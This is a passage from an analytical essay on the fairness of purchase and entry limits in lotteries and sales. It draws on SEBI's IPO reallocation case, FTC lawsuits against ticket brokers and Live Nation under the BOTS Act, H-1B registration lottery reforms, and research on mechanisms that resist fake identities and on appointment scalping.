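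SEBI's *Report of the Committee on reallocation of shares* uses an offer by IDFC, an infrastructure lender, as its main example. It counts accounts as suspect if 500 or more of them passed their shares to the same account before trading began. By this test, 53,700 suspect accounts had received 14.4 million shares, about a tenth of those reserved for small investors. In the other offers the proportion ranged from 0.6% to 29%. IDFC's shares cost 34 rupees and closed at 69.50 on the first day, a gain of 35.50 each, or about 510 million rupees for all the suspect accounts.

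Among people who applied for 200 IDFC shares, the smallest amount, four in 21 succeeded, or about 19%. The committee thought that 23% or 24% would have succeeded without the suspect accounts. On those figures, only about one in 16 to one in 20 of the losers in this group missed out because of those accounts. People who applied for 2,000 shares all received 380, and would have received slightly more without the suspect accounts.

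The committee decided that all genuine applicants had lost something, "whether successful or not", which is close to what Finkelstein's view implies. But it put those who had received no shares first, because the others had at least made money on the shares they got. It refused to cancel the allotment, because that would have hurt honest winners, and rejected a second draw, because some people would have been unlucky twice. It recommended sharing the operators' gains equally among the people who had received nothing. Each could get up to the gain on the smallest allotment, which for IDFC was 200 × 35.50 = 7,100 rupees. Anything left over would go to people who had received only some of the shares they wanted.

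About 122,600 IDFC applicants had received nothing. If they were all genuine, an equal split of the money would have given each about 4,160 rupees. Someone who would otherwise have won 200 shares had lost 7,100 rupees. If an applicant had lost only a chance of winning those shares, a drop of four or five percentage points was worth roughly 300 rupees. An equal payment was therefore too small for displaced applicants and many times the value of a lost chance. The committee said that applicants had only ever had a right to be considered for shares, and that the money "should not be treated as compensation".

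The test for suspect accounts may also have caught innocent people. In *How big really was the IPO scam?*, the lawyer Somasekhar Sundaresan pointed out in 2010 that the appeal tribunal had just ruled on this question. Sundaresan explained that real small investors who applied with their own money could lawfully sell their shares to a large investor before trading began. If some of the 53,700 accounts belonged to such people, the applicants who lost to them had lost to other genuine applicants.

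SEBI eventually identified 1,357,848 people who had received no shares in at least one of the 21 offers. According to TaxGuru's *SEBI Commences Disbursement Process of Disgorged Amount*, nearly two-thirds were due less than 300 rupees, or about $7 at the time. In April 2010 SEBI paid these people in full, except for 83,112 who were due 20 rupees or less, whom it left out because of the cost of sending the money. Those due 300 rupees or more got a first payment of 300 rupees. SEBI (2015) announced a second round of payments, and SEBI (2023) a third. The three rounds came to 562 million rupees, out of the 957 million that the committee thought the suspect accounts had gained. After the third, 142,836 people were still waiting for the rest of their money.

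A loss of 20 rupees may be too small to be worth repaying, but 83,112 such losses could add up to nearly 1.7 million rupees. The small size of each loss is no reason to let the operators keep the money. In its 2011 order, SEBI quoted the appeal tribunal's view that making wrongdoers give up their gains is separate from compensating their victims.

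## Whether a limit binds when the organiser does not enforce it

India's securities regulator tried to catch the people who applied for shares under thousands of names. Suppose instead that the hall has printed "one entry per person" on its form for ten years but has never looked for duplicates or cancelled one. Some regulars have noticed and enter two or three times.

The evader could say that nobody has to follow an unenforced rule. For Green, breaking a rule is cheating only if the rule is enforced even-handedly, and this hall doesn't enforce its limit against anyone. If the limit no longer binds, the other entrants seem unable to accuse the evader of cheating or to claim equal chances based on the hall's announcement.

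### Rules that lapse

Rules sometimes lapse through neglect. Suppose a park has a sign telling people to keep off the grass, but picnickers have sat on the lawn every sunny day for twenty years, and the park's own gardeners eat lunch there. Someone who joins them does nothing wrong, even though the sign is still up. Lawyers call this desuetude when it happens to a law, though courts seldom accept it as a defence.

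The lack of enforcement alone didn't end the rule, though. Suppose a farmer leaves eggs and a money box unattended at the end of a lane. The farmer has never caught, or tried to catch, anyone taking eggs without paying, but someone who takes a dozen without paying has still done wrong. The park is different because nobody there stays on the path out of respect for the sign, and everyone can see that the others have given up on the rule.

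The hall's draw is more like the egg stall. People file extra entries where other entrants can't see them, the limit is still on the form, and many entrants read it, believe it and enter once. Green's condition doesn't help the evader much either. It is presumably meant to protect people whom officials single out for something they let others do, and the hall hasn't singled out the evader.

The number of people who break the rule matters less than one might expect. Someone who files one entry has a 5.26% chance of a ticket if 900 of the 1,000 entrants file two, compared with 6.67% if only 500 do. As more people break the rule, fewer have a complaint, but each complaint is stronger. The argument from fair play probably gets weaker, because 100 people who keep a rule are hardly in a joint enterprise with 900 who ignore it. But the 100 can still say that the hall promised them an equal chance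 and that the 900 knew it. There is nobody left with a complaint only when nobody is keeping to one entry because of the rule.

Some breaches are public. The owners of Elite Events, the broker with 75 accounts for a Metallica concert, appeared in a CBS documentary in April 2025 and, according to the FTC, boasted about their software for getting round limits. The picnickers show a newcomer that anyone may sit down, but the documentary shows only that brokers break the limits, not that ticket sellers have dropped them. A fan who opened a second account after watching it would still have to worry about losing the tickets.

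A few people can hold many extra accounts, so a large number of accounts doesn't mean that many people have given up on the rule. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the FTC alleges that an internal review at Ticketmaster found five brokers with 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, or about 95 tickets per event among the five. In a court brief, the FTC (2026) says that ordinary consumers keep to the limits while professional brokers routinely exceed them. If so, the limits still bind ordinary consumers, and the brokers make their money from them.

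### What the Act forbids

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act bans getting round ticket sellers' controls for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It also forbids selling a ticket obtained this way if the person selling it took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $53,000 per violation.

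The Act doesn't directly forbid exceeding a limit. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, relies heavily on this in its *Notice of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2026). It argues that a limit is only a term of sale, while a control is something like a verification code that stops people from breaking it. On that reading, a fan who enters twice on a website that accepts duplicates has circumvented nothing. The other entrants may still have a complaint against that fan, but this Act doesn't cover it.

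The FTC's case against Key Investment Group uses the first part of the Act. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) sets out the agency's allegation that the firm and its executives created or obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. Some allegedly belonged to friends and family, and the firm allegedly bought hundreds from strangers. The agency also says the firm used thousands of invented names and card numbers, and hundreds of SIM cards to receive the codes Ticketmaster sends to buyers' phones.

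The FTC alleges that, besides the 273 Taylor Swift tickets, the firm used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen concert in New Jersey. The limit was four per customer, and the 1,526 tickets above it would have been enough for 381 other customers to buy four each. The alleged purchases average about 5.5 tickets per account, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's statement that it never exceeds Ticketmaster's limit for each account.

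The size of the whole operation is less clear. When it sued in August 2025, the FTC announced that the firm had bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and had resold some of them for about $64 million. Summarising the same complaint, the judge gives figures of more than 107,265 tickets, bought between November 2022 and December 2023, and about $5.7 million in revenue. The $5.7 million is probably profit, because the judge also gives the revenue from the 1,530 Springsteen tickets as $20,901, less than $14 each. The lower ticket total may cover only some of the purchases, but the judge doesn't explain the difference.

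Key Investment Group asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it doesn't use bots and that Ticketmaster doesn't enforce its limits. Chief Judge George Russell refused in April 2026, holding that the Act applies to "any person" and that whether it applies "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies". Russell also cited a brief from two senators, one of whom had drafted the Act. They wrote that the root problem was scalpers who "did not play by the rules", with or without bots.

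Russell was ruling on whether the case could continue, so he assumed that the FTC's allegations were true. He left for later the question of whether Ticketmaster had in fact condoned the firm's buying.

Elite Events settled in July 2026, so no court has tested the allegations against it. The FTC says the firm got round the limits for more than 2,400 events, using hundreds of agents, many of them abroad. The proposed order sets a penalty of more than $10.7 million but suspends most of it once the firm and its owners have paid $300,000, because they can't afford the rest. The order also bans them from using multiple accounts to get round purchase limits, and from paying for tickets with a card in anyone else's name.

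### Tacit permission

Permission can be given without words. If a landowner watches a neighbour take a short cut across a field every day for years, and waves, the neighbour can reasonably assume it's allowed. Key Investment Group, in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), says Ticketmaster has known about and approved of the company's ticket buying since at least 2018.

The FTC's other big case gives this argument some support. In September 2025 the agency and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster. According to the summary of the complaint in *FTC and AGs Rally for Fans in Ticketmaster and Live Nation Lawsuit* (Singer, Chun and Stempson, 2025), the companies admitted in an internal email that they "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who exceed the limits. The complaint also alleges that Ticketmaster gave brokers software for managing their tickets, and that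 it could collect fees on a ticket three times: from the broker on buying it, from the broker on reselling it, and from the fan who finally used it. According to the FTC, an internal analysis estimated that stopping brokers from evading the controls would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

Live Nation uses these allegations in its defence. Its lawyers argue that if Ticketmaster allowed brokers to exceed the limits, the brokers didn't circumvent anything, so Ticketmaster can't have resold tickets obtained by circumvention. Key Investment Group makes much the same argument in its own defence. On this argument, a seller and a broker each have a stronger defence the more closely they work together, even though fans lose just as many tickets.

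The FTC describes Ticketmaster as the target of evasion in Maryland and as a willing partner in California. Live Nation's lawyers told the California court in May 2026 that Russell had repeatedly treated Ticketmaster as the victim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*. Both descriptions could be true, even if they seem inconsistent. A nightclub may check everybody's age at the door and ignore teenagers who got in through a window, so long as they buy drinks, but those teenagers have still evaded the check.

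The disguises also count against tacit permission, because people who have permission don't need to hide what they are doing. In October 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a Californian broker. They allege that it used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to one Beyoncé concert in 2023, and that it has bought more than 18.5 million tickets since 2022. ConsumerAffairs reports the allegation that when ticket sellers blocked suspicious purchases, the firm's workers made small changes to names or addresses and tried again. If so, the workers knew they didn't have permission, because the sellers had just refused it. REPS had not responded publicly by October 17.

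A broker might reply that a big company's resale staff may welcome brokers while its software blocks them, and that a broker may come to see false names as part of the arrangement. That could well be true of some brokers, and it would make it harder for Ticketmaster to complain about them. But Ticketmaster may also have put up with what it couldn't stop, and tolerating past breaches doesn't mean agreeing to future ones. Live Nation says that the company has spent more than $1 billion since 2010 on fighting scalpers, and that in 2025 it blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day.

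### Who can waive the limit

Suppose a seller gave a broker written permission to exceed the limit. Someone who owns a right can usually waive it. If I lend you $50, I can tell you not to pay it back, but I can't cancel the $50 you owe my sister.

If a purchase limit is purely the organiser's own policy, the organiser is free to waive it, but Ticketmaster may not be. Live Nation and the FTC agree that event organisers, not Ticketmaster, set the limits. The FTC adds that artists put them in their contracts with Ticketmaster so that more fans can get in. A ticket seller that secretly lets brokers exceed an artist's limit is therefore waiving someone else's rule for its own gain.

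If the entrants have a claim to the protection the limit gives them, neither the artist nor the seller can waive it without telling them. The organiser can still change the rules openly. Before entries open, the hall can replace "one entry per person" with "enter as often as you like" without taking away anything it had promised. Once people have entered, it would have to tell all of them and give them time to file more entries or withdraw. This would be harder to do fairly if people had already paid for travel to the town.

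A secret exception is different. A teacher announces that an exam will last an hour, then whispers to one pupil, Daniel, that he can have two. The rest of the class have a complaint against the teacher, and whether they also have one against Daniel depends on what he knows. He has done nothing wrong if he thinks the teacher told everybody the same thing, but if he knows that the others will stop writing after an hour because they believe they have to, he is helping the teacher to cheat them.

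A broker is in Daniel's position, but can hardly claim not to know what other buyers have been told. The FTC quotes a Ticketmaster page with the words "There is a strict eight (8) ticket limit for this event", and a broker who buys hundreds of tickets through that page knows that fans are reading the same words. Ticketmaster's permission might mean that the broker isn't deceiving Ticketmaster, but it doesn't mean that the fans have consented.

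Live Nation replies that it never promised to catch everybody, and that it reserves the right to cancel tickets over the limit but has no duty to. That's reasonable in part, since no seller could promise perfect enforcement, and one that misses some duplicates after an honest search hasn't broken its word. But a policy of not looking is harder to defend, because an entrant who reads "strict" will expect the seller at least to try.

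Live Nation also argues that the limits didn't affect what fans did, because fans had nowhere else to buy tickets at the original price. The FTC answers that fans who knew the truth could have chosen not to waste time competing with brokers. This dispute is about whether the statements were "material", meaning likely to affect customers' choices, which they must be to count as deceptive advertising. Live Nation's argument is a weak answer to the fans' moral complaint, because people with nowhere else to go depend on a limit more than people who can walk away. The limit also probably affected what many fans did, because it gave them a reason to use only one account.

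On September 28, 2026, the California court refused to dismiss the case. *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge found the suit plausibly alleges Ticketmaster didn't enforce its own policies. Live Nation then denied the allegations and raised 16 defences, including that independent scalpers caused any harm. *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the FTC told the court on November 19 that the companies couldn't escape the suit by blaming scalpers they hadn't named. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

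Live Nation also warns that the lawsuit could backfire. Houghton (2026) explains in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* that a company with no limits or controls can't break the Act. If sellers risk a penalty whenever a broker gets past their controls, they may drop their limits, which would be bad for most fans. But the second part of the Act applies to sellers who took part in the evasion, had control over it, or knew or should have known about it, so a seller that looks for evasion and acts on what it finds should have less to fear. If a seller doesn't intend to enforce a limit, fans are probably better off knowing that, because they can then decide whether the sale is worth their time.

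### Entering twice in self-defence

People who enter the hall's draw twice are most sympathetic when they would rather not. Nadia entered once in every previous year, but this year she enters twice because a colleague tells her that half the entrants do. She says she only wants to stop falling behind, not to get ahead of anyone.

If everybody kept to the limit, Nadia could expect 0.1 of a ticket. The table shows what she can expect when some of the other 999 entrants file two entries and the rest file one.

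| Others who file two entries | Nadia's expected tickets with one entry | With two entries | Share of her gain that comes from people who filed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.198 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.182 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 33% |
| 900 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 5% |
| 990 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.5% |

The last column follows because Nadia's second entry lowers every other entry's chance of winning by the same amount. If *d* of the 999 others file two entries each, the 999 have 999 + *d* entries in total, and 999 − *d* of these belong to people who filed one. The honest entrants therefore bear (999 − *d*)/(999 + *d*) of the others' combined loss.

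If only ten others enter twice, Nadia can't justify her second entry as self-defence. It gives her almost double her fair share, and nearly all of the gain comes from people who have done nothing to her. Someone whose coat goes missing in a restaurant can't make up for it by taking another diner's. If 990 others enter twice, it would be harsh to blame her for doing the same, because her second entry only brings her back to her fair share and takes almost nothing from the nine others who kept the rule.

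If half of them do it, as her colleague said, joining them gives her a third more than her fair share, and a third of what she gains comes from honest people. But if she keeps to one entry, she has only two-thirds of her fair share, and the others are to blame. She could reasonably say that nobody has a duty to go on losing, and the honest entrants could reasonably reply that they are losing too and she has made it worse. Their argument seems slightly stronger, though they have far more reason to complain about the 500 who started it than about her.

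Nadia also doesn't know which row of the table applies to her. Her only evidence is a colleague's remark, which is convenient for her to believe. If everyone acted on rumours like this, a draw in which ten people cheated could turn into one in which nearly everybody did, each in self-defence.

The limited evidence from the ticket cases points to a few brokers with a great many accounts rather than many fans with two. This weakens a fan's argument that opening a second account is self-defence against brokers. Suppose 100,000 accounts joined a randomly ordered queue for the Beyoncé concert, and 1,300 of them belonged to the broker REPS. About 99% of what a fan gained from a second account would come from other fans, and only about 1% from REPS.

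Brokers can make the same argument. Key Investment Group says that practically the whole resale trade uses multiple accounts, so a broker who stuck to one would presumably go out of business. But this isn't self-defence, whatever good reselling does. Nadia is trying to get back to the one-in-ten chance that the hall meant her to have, whereas a broker with one account would still have a full customer's allowance, and the extra tickets it needs to keep up with its rivals come largely from fans.

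The argument is stronger where people have a claim to the good itself. Suppose a patient at the clinic finds out that nearly everyone else books under two names. If she keeps to one, she may go without a doctor's appointment that the clinic owes her. She has more reason than Nadia to protect her place, and waiting for the clinic to fix its booking system may be dangerous.

Nadia would lose little by first telling the hall what she has heard and asking it to look for duplicates. If it won't, she can tell the other entrants, who could then decide whether to enter twice as well. If they all did, everybody would be back to about one chance in ten, but each would have filled in a second form.

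## Whether identity checks can make the count true, and what they cost

To find duplicates, as Nadia asked, the hall has to check who people are, because sorting its list won't expose invented names such as Pat Smith. These checks take time, and some honest people fail them. The hall would be better off sharing out tickets in a way that made extra identities useless, because then it wouldn't need to check anybody.

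### What an organiser can do without checks

Pan and colleagues looked for such a method in the simplest case, where there is one ticket and each person has a maximum price they would pay. They set five conditions.

- Somebody always gets the ticket.
- The method treats bidders alike, so if two people swap bids, they swap prospects.
- Someone who bids nothing pays nothing.
- Whatever the others bid, nobody can do better than by bidding their true top price.
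- Nobody who bids honestly can gain by inventing another bidder, whatever that bidder offers.

A free draw fails the last condition. If two people enter, each has a one-in-two chance of winning, but one of them can raise that to two in three by inventing a third entrant.

A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, meets all five. Suppose Paul bids $90, the most he would pay, and the next-highest bid is $70. Paul wins, pays $70 and is $20 better off. If he also bids under a false name, a false bid below $70 changes nothing, and one of $80 makes him pay $10 more. A false bid of $100 wins him the ticket for $90, so he gains nothing.

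Pan and colleagues prove that no other method meets all five conditions. Their proof starts with a crowd in which everyone except Paul would pay $70. If a method gives Paul some chance of losing and splits the remaining chance of winning equally among the others, Paul can invent another $70 bidder, who gets an equal share. The invented bidder never pays more than $70 per win on average, so Paul gains at least $20 each time it wins.

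The method can deter Paul only by making him worse off in some other way whenever the number of bidders rises. If there are two real bidders, the invented one gets half of whatever chance of winning Paul doesn't have. With three it gets a third, and with four a quarter. The penalties therefore have to add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, but Paul has at most $90 to lose. So the method can't keep reserving even a small fixed chance for the others as bidders are added, and with enough of them Paul must be almost certain to win.

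The same is true of anyone who bids slightly over $70, so with many rivals Paul pays about $70 and gains about $20. Adding rivals never makes him better off, so he must also gain at least $20 against a single $70 rival.

Now suppose Paul has one rival, whose top price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $90. The other conditions fix Paul's average gain at exactly $45. But he must gain at least the difference between $90 and his rival's price, and that difference also averages $45. This leaves no room to give the lower bidder a chance of winning, so the higher bidder always wins. Pan and colleagues extend the result to any number of bidders and show that a more elaborate procedure wouldn't help.

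An organiser who can't check identities and doesn't want an auction has to give up one of the conditions. In a raffle, someone who buys ten $1 entries has the same chance whether they buy them in one name or in ten. But the best number to buy depends on what everyone else does, and richer people can buy more. Another of Pan and colleagues' examples gives up the condition that somebody always gets the ticket. Each extra bidder halves the probability that anyone wins, so inventing bidders is pointless. But with ten bidders, the ticket would go to nobody more than 99.9% of the time.

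### Many tickets and one per buyer

The proof covers only a single item, and Pan and colleagues found an exception when there are several and each buyer has a use for only one. For the hall's 100 tickets, their method would draw lots among the 101 highest bidders, giving each a 99% chance. (If the 101st bid were less than a hundredth of the highest, the method would hold an ordinary auction instead.) A second identity would not be worth buying, because it would cost about as much as another ticket and add at most one percentage point to the buyer's chance.

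This lottery excludes the other 899 people because they bid too little, and its winners pay close to the market price, so it is hardly the lottery the hall wanted. It also depends on the assumption that nobody has a use for a second ticket, but anyone who can resell one does.

The exception for bidders who need only break even on average, against honest rivals, is no better for poor fans. Under it, several high bidders can draw lots for a single ticket, but the price rises with the number of bidders, so each invented bidder raises it. If ten people's top prices are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the price is $90, and more than one person bids that much only about a quarter of the time. With a thousand people, the price is $99.90.

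So none of these methods gives a fan with $20 one chance in ten. If the ticket is cheap and the draw is random, each extra entry is worth having until something makes it expensive or useless. Pan and colleagues leave open how much a small cost per identity would help. In practice, the usual way to discourage extra identities is to ask for something that is hard to get twice, such as a passport.

### Counting people instead of registrations

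The US government tried this in its lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign workers temporarily for jobs that normally need a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Since 2020, employers have first had to register each worker online. If there are too many registrations, USCIS, the US immigration agency, draws lots.

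At first, the H-1B lottery selected from registrations. An employer could register a worker only once, but several employers could register the same worker, giving that worker several chances without a false name. The figures come from USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* and are for fiscal years, so employers registered workers for 2024 in March 2023.

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For workers with several | Share | Selected, as a share of eligible |
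|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% | 46% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% | 44% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% | 27% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% | 25% |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% | 29% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% | 35% |

In the H-1B lottery for fiscal year 2024, a single registration had about a 25% chance of selection. Someone with four had roughly a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of missing out with all of them, and so about a 68% chance of being picked at least once. This estimate is rough because it ignores the separate quota for advanced degrees and combines two rounds of selection. USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Registration Update* (2023) reports 110,791 first-round selections. In that round alone, one registration had a 15% chance and four had a 47% chance.

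Extra registrations became more valuable as more people used them. In 2021, four registrations would have given a worker about twice the chance that one did, but by 2024 they gave nearly three times the chance.

Multiple registrations lowered the odds for the 350,103 workers who had only one in 2024. The other 408,891 registrations covered at most about 204,000 people, since each person had at least two, so no more than about 555,000 people were in the draw. If USCIS had picked 110,791 people in the first round instead of 110,791 registrations, everyone would have had at least a 20% chance, up from 15% for workers with one registration.

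Some workers with several registrations had several job offers, which the rules allowed. Employers had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that each offer was genuine and that they hadn't worked with anyone else to raise a worker's chances unfairly. USCIS suspected that some employers had colluded in this way. The difference between honest offers and collusion matters a great deal on the cheating view. On the equal-chances view, someone with one job offer could complain about the draw in either case, but if the other workers' offers were honest, the complaint could only be against the government.

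The Department of Homeland Security, which USCIS belongs to, changed the draw from 2025 so that each worker is entered once, however many employers register them (DHS, 2024). Employers have to give the worker's passport or travel document number, and may not register a worker under more than one. If the draw picks a worker, every employer that registered them may apply for the visa. Several offers are still useful because the worker can choose between them, but they no longer improve the odds. USCIS therefore doesn't have to work out which offers are genuine to keep the chances equal.

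### Did the change work?

Registrations for workers with multiple registrations fell by 88% in the first year of the new rule. Other things changed at about the same time, so the drop is weaker evidence than it looks that people had been filing extra registrations to improve their odds.

USCIS had begun extensive fraud investigations into the 2023 and 2024 draws, denying or revoking visa petitions and referring cases for prosecution. It credits both the investigations and the new rule for the fall in registrations. In March 2024, employers might have decided against colluding because they feared investigation or because they thought the new rule made it useless, and the figures can't separate the two effects. The declaration under penalty of perjury clearly hadn't been enough, since employers were already signing it when registrations peaked.

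The registration fee explains less. It rose from $10 to $215 only for the 2026 draw, so it can't have caused the big fall the year before, though it may well have contributed to the fall in 2026. The number of workers with only one registration dropped by 21% that year, which suggests that employers had become choosier in general.

Most of the extra registrations seem to have disappeared in 2025 rather than gone unnoticed. USCIS can count only the duplicates it recognises, but eligible registrations as a whole fell by almost 290,000. A fall in demand doesn't explain this either. Registrations for workers with only one rose by 21% that year, probably in part because some workers who would once have had several now had one.

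### When the organiser hands out the extra entries

For 2027 the government made the chances unequal on purpose. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) sorts job offers into four levels by how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. A worker at the lowest level goes into the draw once and a worker at the highest level four times, though nobody can win more than one place.

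If the hall did this with 250 of its 1,000 fans at each level, a fan at the bottom would have about a 4% chance of a ticket and one at the top nearly 16%. This would reduce the bottom fans' chances more than one evader with 50 entries does. But they would know the odds, and the fans at the top would have followed the rules. Any complaint would be against the hall, for treating some claims as four times as strong as others.

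DHS says the weighting serves Congress's aim of bringing in skilled workers. Whether salary is a good measure of skill is debatable, and recent graduates tend to start at the lowest wage level. *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*, from the personnel managers' association SHRM, reports that only 17.7% of the registrations selected in 2026 under the new system were at that level. Calculating that level's odds would also require knowing how many registrations it had. National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026) noted at the end of July that USCIS had not yet published detailed selection rates.

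Registrations fell again, by 38.5% to 211,600. The weighting is one possible reason. Another is the $100,000 charge the government imposed in September 2025 on new petitions for workers abroad. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the charge has deterred most companies from recruiting large numbers of people overseas.

The weighting also gives employers something new to exaggerate. DHS had to respond to worries that employers would manipulate wages, job classifications and work locations to get a higher level. A passport shows that two registrations are for the same worker, but not whether the salary is real, so a government that weights entries also has to check the information it bases the weights on.

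### Checking at the door

USCIS asks for a passport number before the draw. An organiser can also let people enter under any name and check their documents only when those people arrive, as long as nobody can change the name in between.

Many online booking systems fail the last condition. Hakimov and colleagues began studying them after the German Foreign Office asked for help with appointments at its consulates. The consulates checked identities at the interview, but by then scalpers had cancelled each booking made under an invented name and rebooked the slot under a customer's. The Foreign Office tried reopening cancelled slots after a delay, adding slots, and handing the work to private firms, but the scalpers carried on.

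Hakimov and colleagues propose a draw, perhaps held once a day. It prevents that switch because a cancelled slot goes into the next round.

They tested both systems on 240 people at a laboratory in Berlin, divided into 40 groups of one scalper and five appointment seekers. Each round had four slots, and either all five seekers wanted one or only three did. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to each seeker who wanted one, at two cents a point. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market, then name a price. In the draw, a scalper who had entered could submit up to ten million applications.

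Over 40 rounds, each group played the two booking systems at high and low demand and then repeated all four combinations. The 2019 version of the paper gives these results for the repeat.

| Booking system | Demand | Scalpers who entered | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 people for 4 slots | 79% | 22.8 points |
| First come, first served | 3 people for 4 slots | 47% | a loss |
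| Draw | 5 people for 4 slots | 20.5% | a loss of 22.7 |
| Draw | 3 people for 4 slots | 7.5% | a loss of 10 |

When slots were allocated by draw and demand was high, scalpers entered 137 times over the whole experiment and made a profit only twice. Even in the first-come, first-served system they earned less than theory predicted, because many seekers refused to buy even when the price was below what the slot was worth to them. Hakimov and colleagues think these seekers were trying to discourage the scalpers.

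Every group used the first-come, first-served system before the draw, so some scalpers may just have learned to be cautious. But they came back in large numbers when the old system returned, which suggests that the draw itself kept them out. Hakimov and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their published article.

The experiment shows what scalpers do when the identity check at the door is perfect, because the computer wouldn't let them sell a slot they had won under an invented name. It doesn't test whether identity checks work. If nobody looked at documents, a scalper who flooded the draw with invented names could tell each customer which name to give. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021), a summary of the research, says the draw is unlikely to work for big concerts and sporting events because checking everyone's identity there is too much trouble.

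Deposits are a poor substitute for identity checks. In an appendix, Hakimov and colleagues give an example in which 20 people want 15 slots and the scalper loses a deposit on every slot booked under a false name. The scalper still makes money by charging 28 per slot. A person who values a slot at 36 has a 97% chance of getting one by paying the scalper and only a 21% chance by applying directly, so most people pay. Deposits do stop scalpers when there are enough slots for everyone, but then an organiser needs a limit much less.

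### What a door check would do for the hall

Suppose the evader files one entry under their own name and 49 under invented ones, and the hall checks documents when people collect their tickets. If the person named on an entry doesn't collect the ticket, it goes to the next entry in the random order. Since the 49 invented people never appear, removing their entries leaves the 1,000 real people in a random order, and everyone, including the evader, has exactly a 10% chance.

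Earlier, when the hall recognised the evader at collection but let them keep one winning ticket, the evader still had a 99.4% chance of getting in. The difference now is that only one of their 50 entries can produce a ticket they can use.

If the hall can't pass on the unclaimed tickets in time, the evader gains nothing, but everyone's chance still drops to 9.53% and between four and five seats stay empty on average. So the hall should check identities a few days before the concert as well as on the night.

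A door check also catches the broker who pays 500 strangers to enter the lottery, since the strangers can't hand over their tickets. A check at registration would let them all through, because each is a real person with a real passport. The door check would not harm the 500 clients of a form-filling service, who will come to the concert themselves. In this respect, checking who uses a ticket fits the hall's purpose better than checking who applied for it.

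### People who fail the check

DHS's first proposal for its new H-1B draw rule would have accepted only passports. Commenters pointed out that some stateless people and refugees can't get one. DHS changed the final rule to also accept other travel documents valid for entering the US.

An honest worker's documents may also stop matching, for example because the worker has married and taken a new name, changed gender identity or replaced a stolen passport. The rule allows USCIS to accept such a mismatch but doesn't require it to, so the worker may have to persuade an official that they are the same person.

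Innocent mistakes can also get a worker disqualified. USCIS lists entering the same worker twice as one of the two most common errors that employers make. If an employer doesn't notice before registration closes, USCIS throws out all that employer's registrations for the worker, not just the extra one. A worker with no other offer then loses any chance of selection because of the employer's mistake. Keeping one of the two entries would protect the other workers just as well, though USCIS is understandably strict because it can't tell a mistake from an attempt to cheat.

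If the hall requires passports and 50 of the 1,000 fans don't have one, those 50 have no chance of a ticket, and the chance for each of the other 950 rises to 10.5%. Together, the 50 lose an average of five tickets, slightly more than one evader with 50 entries takes from everyone else.

If there is only one evader, the check does about as much harm as it prevents, and does it to fewer people. Suppose instead that ten people each file 50 entries. Without a check, everyone else has a 6.7% chance. With the check, people with passports have a 10.5% chance, and the 50 without passports have none. Most fans would be glad of it. But the 50 have as strong a claim as anyone, and shutting them out to protect other people's equal chances is hard to defend if the hall could accept another document or let someone vouch for them.

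A worker who wins an H-1B place will need a travel document to enter the US anyway, so asking for one earlier excludes few people who could have used the visa. But fans don't need a passport to attend a concert, so requiring one would exclude people who could have used a ticket. The hall only needs evidence that each fan is a different person, and should accept any that is nearly as good as a passport.

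### Privacy and giving tickets away

A check before the draw collects documents from everyone, including the losers. In the 2026 H-1B draw, employers registered about 339,000 people, and USCIS picked 118,660. The government therefore collected passport details from roughly 220,000 people who weren't picked, though it will see many of those passports at some point anyway because it issues visas. The hall would be asking 1,000 fans for documents so that 100 could buy a $20 ticket. If it checked fans when they collected their tickets, it would need documents only from the winners and whoever replaces the no-shows.

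The hall could reduce the privacy risk further by looking at a document without copying it. That would protect most fans, but not the woman hiding from a violent former partner, who may not want her real name on any list. Staff could check her documents once and let her collect a ticket under an agreed name. A way to prove that she is one distinct person without revealing who she is would suit her even better, if it were reliable.

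Checks needn't cost much where people already hold the documents. DHS estimated that its changes would save about $2.2 million a year overall. A concert hall that has to check every ticket holder's identity card before a show has no such savings, and the checks make people wait longer in the queue.

Identity checks do more harm to people who can't use their tickets. A door check works because the name on a ticket can't change, but the same rule stops a fan with flu from giving her ticket to her sister. It also prevents most of the useful resales, such as Maria selling her ticket to Paul. One compromise, suggested by the appointment draw, is for the hall to take the ticket back, refund the price and offer it to the next person on its list. The seat would be filled and nobody could profit from a false name, though the fan still couldn't choose who got the ticket.

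Whether to make a booking non-transferable depends on what is being offered. A driving licence appointment is useful only to the applicant, so almost no one loses anything if it can't be transferred. But people often buy concert tickets as presents or for friends who haven't decided yet, and a hall with few evaders might reasonably accept some extra entries so that people can keep doing this.

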